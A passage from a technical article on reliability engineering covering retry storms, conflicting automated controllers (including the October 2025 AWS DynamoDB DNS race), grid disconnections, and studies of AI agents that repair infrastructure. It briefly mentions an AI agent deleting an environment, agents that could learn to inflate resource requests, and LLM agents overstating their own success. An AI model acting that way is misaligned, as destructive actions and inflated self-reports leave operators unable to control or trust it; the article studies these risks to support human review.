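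Many programs use exponential backoff, waiting longer before each new attempt. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that it ended the retry storm in their model, where clients retried indefinitely and the waits could keep growing. Backoff would help the checkout service less. A 30-second stall leaves a backlog of 21,000 original requests, which takes 70 seconds to clear with spare capacity of 300 requests a second. If the app makes both retries within a few seconds, they arrive while the queue is still full.

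Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server answer new requests before retries, which avoids the delay. The server must be able to distinguish new requests from retries, and customers who have already waited longest may wait longer still.

Load shedding works even if clients behave badly, as long as refusing a request takes much less work than answering it. If a refusal takes 5 per cent of the work of an answer, the checkout service can face 2,100 attempts a second and still answer about 940 of them, more than its 700 customers need. If a refusal takes half as much work as an answer, refusing all 2,100 would use more than the service's capacity. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload* notes that for a simple lookup in memory, refusing can take almost as much work as answering. In that case, the edge of the network or the client's own software has to refuse requests before they reach the service.

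Operators who reduce incoming traffic by hand need to bring it below the stable threshold. For the shop, that means turning away more than half of its customers until the queue is empty, then readmitting them gradually. A smaller cut would turn customers away without ending the outage. Huang and colleagues found that engineers who don't understand the loop struggle to judge how much to cut, which prolongs outages.

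The USENIX slides recommend dropping background work before requests that a person is waiting for. Brooker doubts that many systems can do this, because their requests depend on one another in complicated ways or because the business won't accept the ranking. Agreeing on what to drop first is easier before an outage than during one.

A circuit breaker is software that stops sending requests to a component once errors or delays pass a limit. After a pause, it lets a few requests through and restores the rest if they succeed. The pause gives the component time to recover, but a breaker can also make a small fault worse. If a database fails 20 per cent of requests and the breaker trips at 10 per cent, it also blocks the 80 per cent that would have worked. If hundreds of clients then reconnect at once, they can overload the database again, so breakers should restore traffic in steps, as GitHub's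 engineers did by hand.

Brooker also objects that changing the rules during an overload makes a system harder to understand. A breaker that trips once a year puts the system into a state that engineers have rarely seen. Engineers can reduce this risk by tripping the breaker on purpose at quiet times.

Headroom, the spare capacity above current load, needs no special behaviour during a failure, but the operator pays for it all the time. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko (2024) argues that staying out of the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible and in other cases too wasteful to be a general solution. For the shop, full protection without a retry budget would mean keeping servers two thirds idle. It makes more sense to reduce amplification first and then buy enough headroom for the triggers the team expects, such as losing one site during a deployment.

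An autoscaler can supply some of that capacity when it is needed. If the shop's ten servers are at 100 per cent processor use and the target is 70 per cent, the Kubernetes formula raises the number of servers to 15, and then to 22 if use stays at 100 per cent. That is enough for 2,200 requests a second, but only once the new servers have started and if the database can keep up. Huang and colleagues point out that losing a cache that answers 99 per cent of requests multiplies the load by a hundred, which few autoscalers could match in time or at a reasonable cost.

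Growth also uses up headroom. In August, GitHub moved a third of its Actions jobs away from a crowded cluster, which lowered peak processor use in the cluster's cache from 98 to 80 per cent. GitHub estimated the move would add three months of headroom. If use climbs back to 98 per cent in that time, load is growing by about 7 per cent a month. At that rate, a safety margin calculated once a year would be out of date long before the next review.

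## Finding conflicts between automated controllers

Two controllers that each work exactly as intended can together break a service, even one with plenty of spare capacity. Testing each controller separately misses these failures because they come from how the controllers' actions combine.

### How correct controllers clash

*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) collects 16 Kubernetes failures caused by interactions, mostly between controllers or between a controller and an event such as maintenance. In one, users applied an updated settings file that left out the number of copies of a program to run, so Kubernetes used its default of one. The settings file and the autoscaler both set this number, and the later write replaces the earlier one. At the online shop, the same update would cut the checkout program from the fifteen copies its autoscaler had chosen to one during a sale.

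A controller can also treat a state that another controller allows as a fault. In a second case, a scheduler had to place ten copies on five machines. Its settings favoured an even spread, but also regular machines over cheaper interruptible ones. It could not satisfy both preferences, so it placed the copies unevenly, which its settings allowed. The cluster also ran a descheduler, a program that evicts badly placed copies, which treated the even spread as compulsory. It evicted some copies, another controller replaced them to keep the total at ten, and the scheduler placed the replacements in the same uneven pattern, so the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

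Other conflicts arise when one controller acts on another's unfinished work. If a health checker tests a new server before another program has connected it to the network, the checker will report a working server as broken. This happened at AWS on 20 October 2025, several hours into an outage that began when two programs wrote the same record.

### How AWS deleted the address of its own database

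DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. In each region, it has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which direct programs to its load balancers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two software components that keep these records up to date. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a new plan, which lists the load balancers to use and each one's share of the traffic. The DNS Enactor applies the plans. Three copies of it run independently in separate zones of the region, so that updates continue if one fails.

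Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the endpoints (the names that programs connect to) and retries any that another Enactor is updating. When it finishes, it starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.

The failure happened in five steps. The plan numbers here are invented.

1. Enactor A confirms that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force and starts to apply it. Unusually long delays hold it up.
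2. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor B picks up plan 140 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
3. Enactor B starts its clean-up. At the same moment, Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. Its check was correct when it ran, but it is now out of date.
4. The clean-up finds that plan 100 is far older than plan 140 and deletes it. Because plan 100 is now in force, every network address for the endpoint disappears.
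5. The missing plan leaves the records in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor can apply a newer plan.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, programs that looked up DynamoDB's public address in Northern Virginia got an empty answer. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the recovery. They restored all DNS records by 2:25, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded the old answers.

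### Why the outage lasted another eleven hours

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, but AWS could not start new ones. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease on each physical server and has to renew it with a check every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the night. A physical server without a lease cannot accept new virtual servers.

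When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue. This was a metastable failure, because the retries kept the queue full after DynamoDB had recovered. AWS had no established procedure for it. After trying several other remedies, engineers began at 4:14 a.m. to limit incoming work and restart selected managers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

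The new virtual servers then needed network settings from another program, Network Manager, which had a large backlog. Health checkers for AWS's Network Load Balancer put these servers into service before their settings arrived. A server would fail one check and pass the next, so load balancers and the servers behind them kept dropping out of DNS and returning. The constant switching overloaded the health checkers and delayed their checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took working capacity out of service in whole zones.

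Other controllers reacted to the same symptoms. From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks triggered the shutdown of servers needed by the internal systems of AWS Lambda, a service that runs short pieces of code on demand. AWS was still struggling to start replacements. Amazon Redshift, a data-warehouse service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. It began doing this for some clusters while no new machines were available, which left those clusters stuck and unusable. Operators restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after the DNS repair.

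The table separates what the software did by itself from what engineers had to do.

| Failure | Automatic steps | Human steps | Pacific time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty DNS record | Enactors overwrote the new plan, deleted the old one and could not apply another | Found the cause and restored the records | 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. |
| Expired leases | The lease manager retried until its queue overwhelmed it | Limited incoming work and restarted managers | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. |
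| Late network settings | Network Manager fell behind on its backlog | Reduced its load | 6:21 to 10:36 a.m. |
| Flickering health checks | Health checkers removed and restored working servers, then failed over whole zones | Turned off automatic failover | 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. |
| Limits on new servers | Software refused requests above the limits that engineers had set | Relaxed the limits gradually | Until 1:50 p.m. |

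Engineers had to intervene to end each of these failures. The DNS fault accounts for only 2 hours and 37 minutes of the roughly 14.5-hour event. Fixing the race between the Enactors would have prevented this outage, but something else could cut off DynamoDB for just as long, and the leases would expire in the same way.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on. It is adding a velocity limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. It is also building tests for lease recovery and will limit incoming work in its network-settings system according to queue length. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*, AWS also plans to use formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of software,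 even for systems such as DynamoDB's DNS service.

### Drawing what each controller reads and writes

A drawing of shared settings can reveal conflicts like these before an outage. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every controller, including clean-up jobs, health checkers, deployment tools and scheduled scripts. For each one, write down what it reads and what it changes.
2. Draw an arrow from each setting to every controller that reads it, and from each controller to every setting it writes.
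3. Mark every setting that has more than one writer. Three copies of the same program count as three writers.
4. Look for cycles, where the arrows lead from a controller back to itself.
5. Give each marked setting a single owner, or make every writer check the setting's version at the moment of writing. For each cycle, ask what would happen if one of the arrows took an hour instead of a second.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues' diagram for metastable failures connects components directly. If the diagram also includes settings, readers can see when two controllers write to the same one.

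Engineers can get part of the list from the code. *Cache-Consistent Dynamic Load Balancing for Kubernetes Controllers* (2026) describes a system that balances work between copies of a controller and builds its dependency graph from what each controller declares about the objects it manages. Declarations can be incomplete, so engineers should compare them with the platform's log of actual changes. It is safest to assume that an operations agent writes to everything its credentials let it change.

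For the AWS outage, the list would look like this:

| Controller | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| DNS Planner | Health and capacity of load balancers | New plans |
| Three DNS Enactors | Plans, and which one was applied last | DNS records |
| Clean-up | Age of each plan | Deletes plans, along with the addresses in any plan still in force |
| Lease manager | State of physical servers, with the help of DynamoDB | Leases |
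| Network Manager | Virtual servers that have started or stopped | Network settings |
| Health checkers | Answers from load balancers and the servers behind them | The load balancers' DNS records |

The main endpoint's DNS record has several writers, and the clean-up is the easiest to overlook. It is meant to delete old plans, but deleting a plan that was in force also emptied the DNS record. An engineer might miss this effect and list only plans in the clean-up's last column, so the team needs to check what else each deletion on the list would remove.

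The arrows also lead from the DNS record through DynamoDB, the leases and the network settings to the health checkers, the path the outage followed. The health checkers form their own cycle because removing and restoring servers created work that delayed the next checks.

This analysis benefits from hindsight. A graph drawn in September 2025 would have shown several writers on one record, and therefore where to investigate, but not how long an Enactor could be delayed.

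### One owner, or a check at the moment of writing

The simplest remedy is to let only one controller change each setting. The online shop can remove the number of copies from its settings files and let the autoscaler set it.

AWS had a good reason not to run a single Enactor, since all DNS updates would have stopped whenever it failed. A common compromise is to run several copies and elect one as the leader. That alone would not have made the Enactors safe, because a leader can stall long enough for the others to elect a replacement, then resume and finish its old write before detecting that it has been replaced.

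A version check handles both cases. The DNS record carries the number of the plan in force, and each write includes a condition, such as "apply plan 100 only if the current number is below 100". The system that stores the record compares the numbers and makes the change in one indivisible step. When Enactor A finally reaches the main endpoint, its write fails because the record is already at plan 140. AWS already applied each update as a transaction, which stopped two Enactors from leaving a mixture of two plans on one endpoint, but not from leaving a complete but outdated plan.

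The clean-up also needs to check that a plan is not in force and delete it in a single step. If these are separate steps, the clean-up could find plan 100 unused, Enactor A could then apply it, and the clean-up would delete it anyway. Finally, an Enactor that finds the current plan missing should be able to apply the newest one, so that a mistaken deletion would cause a brief outage instead of one that lasts until an engineer intervenes.

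A race like this can stay hidden for years. Suppose the Planner makes one plan a minute and the clean-up deletes plans that are more than 30 plans behind. An Enactor that normally finishes in seconds would have to be half an hour late before its plan was old enough to delete. A useful test would pause one Enactor for 40 minutes while the others continue, then resume it.

Kubernetes gives every record a version number and can refuse an update based on an old version, but controllers usually read from a local cache, which may lag behind. A controller that has just created five copies of a program might create five more because the first five are not yet in its cache. Version 1.36 added a tool that notes the version of each record a controller writes (Kubernetes, 2026). Before its next pass, the controller can check that its cache includes its own changes, but not whether it includes all changes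 made by other controllers.

A version number also protects only the record that carries it. Suppose a database needs at least two running copies and has three. Two maintenance programs each count three, decide it is safe to stop one, and stop different copies. Each program changes a different record, so both version checks pass, and only one copy is left running.

Garen, a system that the company FriendliAI presented at the EuroSys conference, covers this gap by also checking the records that a decision relied on. It then applies all of a controller's changes together or none of them. *Garen* (2026) reports that many of the 51 consistency bugs its developers analysed in Kubernetes controllers remain unresolved, and that maintainers often reject proposed fixes because they would break compatibility or reduce performance. In the developers' own case studies, Garen resolved 18 of the unresolved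 bugs without manual code changes and added less than 3 per cent to response times.

### Tools that search for these faults

*Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo et al., 2022) presents Sieve, a tool that tests Kubernetes controllers without needing a description of correct behaviour. Sieve first runs a controller normally and records how the cluster changes. It then repeats the run many times, each time crashing the controller or distorting its view of the cluster at one chosen moment. It reports a possible bug if the cluster's final state, or the creations and deletions along the way, differ from those in the normal run.

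It found 46 new bugs in ten widely used controllers, all of which manage databases or similar software. Developers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22 when the paper appeared.

| Situation | Example | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| The controller restarts after crashing partway through a change | A disk never finishes growing | 11 |
| The controller sees an old state of the cluster | It deletes a live database | 19 |
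| The controller misses a change | It leaves the disks of deleted copies behind | 7 |
| Other bugs that appeared during the tests | It creates new copies after someone has deleted the database | 9 |

Twelve of the bugs could cause an application outage and eight could cause data loss. The worst example resembles the AWS race. Someone shuts down a MongoDB database and creates a new one with the same name. The controller then reconnects to a server with old information, reads the order to delete the first database, and deletes the second one with all its data, because it checks the name but not the unique identifier that Kubernetes gives each object.

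Ordinary testing would rarely find such bugs. One of them appears only if the controller crashes within a particular 0.7 milliseconds of a 440-second test. A crash at a random moment would hit that window about once in 630,000 runs, whereas Sieve can trigger the bug every time. Only eight of Sieve's 227 failed tests were false alarms. It finished testing each controller in under seven hours on eleven machines, so a company could run it overnight.

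Gu, Sun and colleagues (2023) later extended this kind of testing in *Acto*. They tested controllers together with the applications those controllers manage, and found 56 serious new bugs in eleven controllers. Xu (2024) reports in *Kubernetes Reliability and Reliable Cloud Infrastructures* that by July 2024 the count had reached 81 bugs in twelve controllers, and that developers had confirmed 62 of the bugs.

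Sieve and Acto examine one controller at a time, while Kivi, which Liu and colleagues built, looks for conflicts between several. It represents six Kubernetes controllers as simplified models and uses a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events, to look for outcomes the operator has forbidden, such as endless eviction. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the size of the cluster, so Kivi starts with the smallest cluster that makes sense and gradually adds machines.

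This works because conflicts seem to appear even in small clusters. Kivi needed at most three machines and six copies of a program to find the failures that Liu and colleagues reproduced. It checked most cases within 100 seconds and all of them within 25 minutes, and it found two new problems in a Kubernetes controller. A team without Kivi can apply this result by testing its controllers together on a very small cluster. But eight test cases can't rule out conflicts that appear only at a larger scale, and Kivi checks models of the controllers rather than their actual code.

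Proof offers a stronger guarantee about a single controller. *Anvil* presents a framework for writing controllers and proving that they eventually bring the cluster to the desired state and keep it there. It describes three verified controllers, for ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and FluentBit, with features and performance comparable to existing ones. If two controllers require different values for the same setting, this property cannot hold for both. A proof about either one must therefore assume that the other does not change the setting, and the read-write graph is a way to check that assumption.

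Outside engineers have also modelled the AWS race. Younas (2025) wrote a simplified version for the model checker Spin and acknowledged the benefit of hindsight. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on that model, starting from ChatGPT's translation of it into TLA+, another language for describing such systems. Models this small take little enough work to write before a system goes live, but they would reveal the race only if they included the clean-up and allowed an Enactor to stall for any length of time.

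### When controllers belong to different owners

AWS could have drawn the whole graph because it owned every controller in it. But data centres and the power grid have separate owners, and each owner may not know how the other's equipment will react.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes what followed in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The line's protection system disconnected it within a fraction of a second, then tried to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. The system was set to try three times at each end of the line. Because the fault was permanent, nearby customers experienced six brief voltage drops in 82 seconds.

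Many data centres in the area had controllers that counted these drops. Typically, three drops within a minute switched a site to backup power, where it stayed until someone reconnected it by hand. The third drop came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid, and it did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres involved at 60. Its headline is more alarming than NERC's findings, since neither voltage nor frequency reached a dangerous level, though operators had to lower the voltage.

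The line's protection worked as designed, and the data centres' counters protected their computers. Spacing out the attempts to reconnect the line could have avoided most of the loss. The first two voltage drops were half a second apart, so the third would have had to come more than a minute after the first to stay below the counters' limit. Delaying the second round of attempts by about 45 seconds would have achieved this, but it would also sometimes keep a line with a temporary fault out of service longer. NERC advises grid companies to consider sensitive customers when they configure these attempts.

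A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, after a conductor came loose on another line in Virginia. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, about 3,800 megawatts of demand disconnected without warning, the most it has ever experienced. A first wave of 2,970 megawatts disconnected within half a minute of the fault. This drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. The figures are preliminary, and the two waves add up to more than the total. In the second wave, data centres reacted to the high voltage that other data centres' protection systems had caused by disconnecting them, much as AWS's health checkers reacted to late network settings.

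In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) attributes the loss to how data centres respond to voltage disturbances, but does not say whether counters were involved. The timing would be consistent with counters, because the first wave of load disconnected just after repeated attempts to reconnect the line. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and customers reconnected within half an hour.

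Binding rules have come slowly. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued in May, reported that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers. It set out seven "Essential Actions", but Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) points out that companies face no penalty for ignoring them. On 16 July, six days before the second event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of 2026. These first standards will not specify which voltage disturbances a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

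Companies that share infrastructure don't have to wait for a regulator to require them to tell one another which signals their automation reacts to, at what thresholds and after what delay. They can also vary those thresholds between sites, so that one disturbance does not make every site leave at the same time.

### Agents competing for the same servers

Similar conflicts can arise inside one company when several operations agents draw on the same capacity. Suppose an outage leaves 100 servers free, and two agents each need 60 to restart a service. Each requests ten at a time. After five rounds, each holds 50, none are left, and neither service can start. If each agent instead has to request all 60 at once, and the allocator grants requests only in full, one agent can restore its service while the other waits, though someone still has to decide beforehand which service goes first.

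Agents with memory could make shortages worse. If the allocator gives each agent half of what it asks for, an agent that needs 60 servers can get them by asking for 120. It could learn this from past incidents and inflate every later request without being given a rule to do so. If people set a limit for each service and the allocator enforces it, agents gain nothing by exaggerating.

Two agents with conflicting goals can also undo each other's changes indefinitely. Imagine a service with enough work to keep 30 servers fully busy. A reliability agent tries to keep average use at or below 60 per cent, which takes at least 50 servers. A cost agent tries to keep it at or above 70 per cent, which allows at most 42. No number of servers satisfies both, so the reliability agent keeps adding eight servers and the cost agent keeps removing them.

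Software can detect this pattern while the system runs. *A Conflict-Aware Resource Management Framework for the Computing Continuum* (2025) describes a program that checks whether each agent's resource limits are still in place and reapplies any that are not. If it reapplies the same limits repeatedly, it marks the agent as conflicting and tracks how long the conflict lasts. An alarm on any setting that keeps changing back and forth would detect much the same conflicts, and would also catch the scheduler and descheduler undoing each other's work. The alarm would not have helped with the DynamoDB record, where a single overwrite was enough to cause the failure.

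## Testing a change before and during release

Many of the failures described so far began with an ordinary change, such as a deployment, a new settings file or a database migration. Four kinds of check can stop a bad change before it reaches the whole system. The first takes milliseconds and the last can take hours, so it makes sense to apply them in this order:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
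| Rules that must always hold | Mistakes that someone has foreseen | Everything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Simulation, or a trial on a copy | Side effects in the parts that the copy reproduces | Effects of real data, real traffic or full size |
| Risk decision | Repairs whose likely gain does not justify the possible damage | Mistakes made with high confidence |
| Canary release, which applies the change to a small share of the system first | Faults that appear quickly in real traffic | Rare faults, delayed faults and overloads that need the whole system |

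### Rules that must always hold

An invariant is a condition that must hold before and after every change. The online shop could require at least ten copies of its checkout program and at least one working address behind every public name. Before applying a change, the software checks the state that would result and rejects the change if that state breaks an invariant.

A test has to check the state a change would produce, because the same operation can be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. AWS's clean-up program normally deletes DNS plans that are no longer in use, but in October 2025 it deleted the one in force. A rule that DynamoDB's main endpoint must always have an address would have blocked that deletion. GitHub is adding a similar rule after a failover misrouted traffic on 15 May 2026. Its software will check where traffic would go before completing a failover.

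Rules miss problems where nobody thought to apply them. On 6 May 2026, nearly every attempt to start a comment thread on proposed code on GitHub failed for 3 hours and 50 minutes. The main table could hold 64-bit thread IDs, but a related lookup table still used 32-bit ones, and new IDs had grown too large for it. GitHub already monitored its database columns for this problem, but not the lookup tables. A rule that the lookup table must have room for every ID the main table can hold would have caught the mismatch as soon as engineers made room for larger IDs in the main table.

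### Trying a repair on a simulated copy

A simulation can reveal side effects that nobody foresaw. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, present GuardedAct, which treats every repair that a language model proposes as untrusted code. It works in four steps:

1. The model receives a diagnosis, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements. It proposes a ranked list of repairs of five permitted types: restart a service, drain it, shift traffic, limit requests or restore an earlier configuration.
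2. A sandbox tries out each repair on simple stand-ins for the services. The stand-ins replay the last five minutes of measurements, and the sandbox simulates the next 60 seconds.
3. GuardedAct estimates the blast radius. A nearby service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50 per cent longer than before, or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. GuardedAct multiplies the share of the minute each service spends degraded by a weight for its traffic, then adds up the results.
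4. It computes a score for each repair. A repair that scores at least 0.6 runs automatically, and the rest go to a person.

The score combines the blast radius with a fixed rating for how easily engineers can reverse that type of repair, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for restoring a configuration:

score = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the proposed repairs) × (1 − reversibility)

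This formula's weakness is that it compares each repair with the other proposals instead of with a fixed limit. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 0.30. If the worst proposal has 0.75, the restart scores 0.64 and runs. If the worst has 0.40, the same restart scores about 0.33 and goes to a person, although the predicted damage is identical. Restoring a configuration never scores below 0.90, so it always runs, however much damage the sandbox predicts. Anyone who copies this design should add an absolute limit on blast radius.

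Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a demonstration social network, 100 times each. They compared GuardedAct with a fixed runbook, which prescribes one repair for each fault, and with the same language model acting without a sandbox.

| Method | Trials that recovered | Healthy services degraded by the repair | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, free to propose any repair | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
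| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Language model, five permitted types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

More than half of the reduction in damage came from the list of permitted types, which is much easier to build than a sandbox. GuardedAct also held back about 35 per cent of its actions for people to handle. Holding back the same share at random would have cut the damage from 14.2 to about 9.2 per cent, if the repairs that people handled did no harm. GuardedAct cut it to 5.2 per cent, so its score seems to pick out the dangerous repairs. The simulation added about eight seconds per action, which few operators would mind.

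Two other results are hard to reconcile. With a threshold of 0.3, only 5 per cent of actions went to people and 94 per cent of trials recovered, yet removing the threshold lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points. Sending so few actions to people could hardly have made that much difference, so the benefit of the score itself remains uncertain.

GuardedAct relies on the diagnosis it receives, so it can also run a harmless repair on the wrong service. The sandbox predicts what a repair might break, but someone still has to judge whether the repair is likely to work.

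### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a correct automatic repair saves 30 minutes of waiting for an engineer. A wrong one costs 13 hours, as long as the AWS interruption after Kiro deleted an environment. If p is the probability that the repair is correct, the average gain from acting at once, in minutes, is:

gain = 30p − 780(1 − p)

Acting saves time on average only if p is above 780 ÷ 810, or about 96 per cent. At 98 per cent, it saves almost 14 minutes per incident. At 94 per cent, the accuracy reported for AWS DevOps Agent's diagnoses in preview, it loses almost 19. Most wrong diagnoses would do far less damage than this, but a rare disaster can cancel out the time saved by many quick repairs.

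*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a general version of this rule. If c is the loss from asking a person and w is the loss from a wrong action, both relative to a correct action, the best policy is to act only when confidence is at least 1 − c/w. Here c is 30 minutes and w is 810 minutes. The rule assumes that the person gets the repair right.

Reducing the possible damage is often easier than raising confidence. If the agent's credentials limit the worst mistake to one hour, the threshold falls from 96 to 67 per cent. GuardedAct's threshold of 0.6 isn't comparable with either figure, because its score measures how safely engineers could reverse a repair rather than how likely the repair is to succeed.

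### When the stated confidence is wrong

The rule works only if confidence is well calibrated, meaning that repairs given 90 per cent confidence succeed nine times in ten. Language models often do much worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three AI agents 100 difficult programming tasks, then had the same models review the results and estimate the chance of success.

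| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These were programming tasks rather than infrastructure repairs, and newer models have replaced all three, so the gaps may be different today. But when Gemini rated success as almost certain, it was right only about 20 per cent of the time. An agent that passed the 96 per cent threshold because of such estimates would lose more than ten hours per repair on average, under the assumptions above.

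Operators can recalibrate the estimates by comparing past ones with actual outcomes. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this cut the typical gap between stated and actual success from 42 percentage points to one. It could not make the model better at telling its successes from its failures. Given one of each, the model rated the success higher only 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. After recalibration, most of its estimates would be fairly close to 35 per cent, and they would rarely be high enough for the agent to act. Such an agent should rarely act, but this means that using it saves no time.

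Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs helps some models more than others. In an ordinary review, the reviewer gave 72 per cent of the failed tasks at least a 70 per cent chance of success. When Kaddour and colleagues told it to find problems first, that figure fell to 45 per cent. The cost of each review rose from 23 to 52 cents, which is very little compared with the cost of a 13-hour outage.

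A good average can also hide large errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80 per cent, close to the true 78, but on particular groups of cases it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Operators should check calibration separately for each type of repair, because an agent could be reliable at restarting programs but very poor at changing network routes.

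Ordinary software, rather than the model, should apply the threshold. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for asking, it made the better choice 63.9 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 62.0 per cent without that information. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 78.8 per cent. A one-line comparison in code applies the threshold correctly every time, provided the confidence value it receives is sound.

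Some designs don't use the model's own estimate of its confidence. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a tool for diagnosing Kubernetes faults whose prototype reported a different confidence each time it ran on the same scenario. Its developers replaced the model's estimate with a fixed rule based on how many of the tool's lookups succeeded and how many sources it drew on. The new confidence label is consistent, but it measures how much evidence the tool gathered rather than whether the diagnosis is correct.

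Training may eventually give better estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent's confidence against the final outcome of each task and reduced the typical calibration error from 42 to under 12 percentage points. The model was small and the environments were simulated, and an error of 12 points is still too large for a 96 per cent threshold. An agent that reports 97 per cent confidence could be right only 85 per cent of the time, and acting at that success rate would lose about an hour and a half per repair.

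### Repair with a budget for mistakes

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes software, published in July 2026, that can make one of twelve repairs, ask a person, wait for more evidence or do nothing. Its operator sets a limit on the rate of wrong repairs, meaning those that fail or make matters worse. During training, the software is penalized for each wrong repair, and the penalty keeps rising while the rate is over the limit.

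When a fault occurs, the software estimates three risks for every possible repair: how far the effects could spread, how hard the repair would be to reverse, and how much the outcomes predicted by five separately trained models differ. It rejects any repair that exceeds the limit for any one of these risks. Restarting a database and clearing a cache might each have a 70 per cent chance of success, but the restart is far harder to reverse, and a combined score could hide that difference.

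The software then ranks the remaining repairs, partly by how well similar repairs worked in the eight most similar past incidents. In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. A restart looked like the best match but was too hard to reverse, so the software drained the service's connections instead. The incident was over in 52 seconds.

| Method | Incidents resolved | Wrong repairs | Sent to a person |
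|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without risk checks | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Dai and colleagues' method, fixed threshold for asking | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Dai and colleagues' full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The full method did best, but its lead is smaller than it appears in the table. An incident counts as resolved even if a person solved it. If wrong repairs are a share of all decisions, as the budget's definition implies, then about 17.6 per cent of the repairs the software carried out were wrong, only slightly below the runbook's 18.3 per cent. Most of the gain over the runbook would then come from handing more than a third of the cases to people. In a fairer test, several methods each sent about 34 per cent of cases to people. The full method was modestly better there, with 11.4 per cent wrong repairs against 13.8 to 14.8 per cent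 for the others.

The software also exceeded its limits on wrong repairs, reaching 11.2 per cent when the limit was 10 per cent and 7.8 per cent when it was 5. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not a formal guarantee. An operator who can tolerate at most 5 per cent would need to set a stricter limit and then measure the result.

The software sends engineers a smaller share of cases when they are busy. It sent them 27.8 per cent of cases at half the maximum workload and 2.8 per cent at 80 per cent of the maximum. This protects engineers from interruptions, but they are busiest during large outages, when a wrong repair can do the most damage. Repairs that could affect many systems should wait for human review regardless of workload.

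### How far the test systems resemble production

Both systems ran on small demonstration applications. GuardedAct managed 30 running copies of programs. Dai and colleagues used 41 services on three machines and injected eleven kinds of fault, each with a known cause in a single service. Neither experiment included a chain of failures like the AWS outage of October 2025. Dai and colleagues' software also learned from an artificial history of incidents, which came from a simulated operator that made a quarter of its choices at random.

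The experiments also ended too soon to reveal delayed harm, so a repair that caused another outage the next morning would have counted as a success. Dai and colleagues labelled a repair successful if the measurements recovered within 60 seconds, then reset the whole system. Cai and colleagues gave GuardedAct five minutes.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) grades evidence from offline benchmarks up to controlled comparisons in production. It classes tests with injected faults as benchmark evidence, which shows how methods compare but not how they handle natural failures. Of the 22 language-model systems it audited, only two could change anything, and neither had evidence from a controlled production comparison. For now, these two repair systems are more useful as a source of design ideas than as proof that unattended repair is safe.

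### How many requests a canary needs

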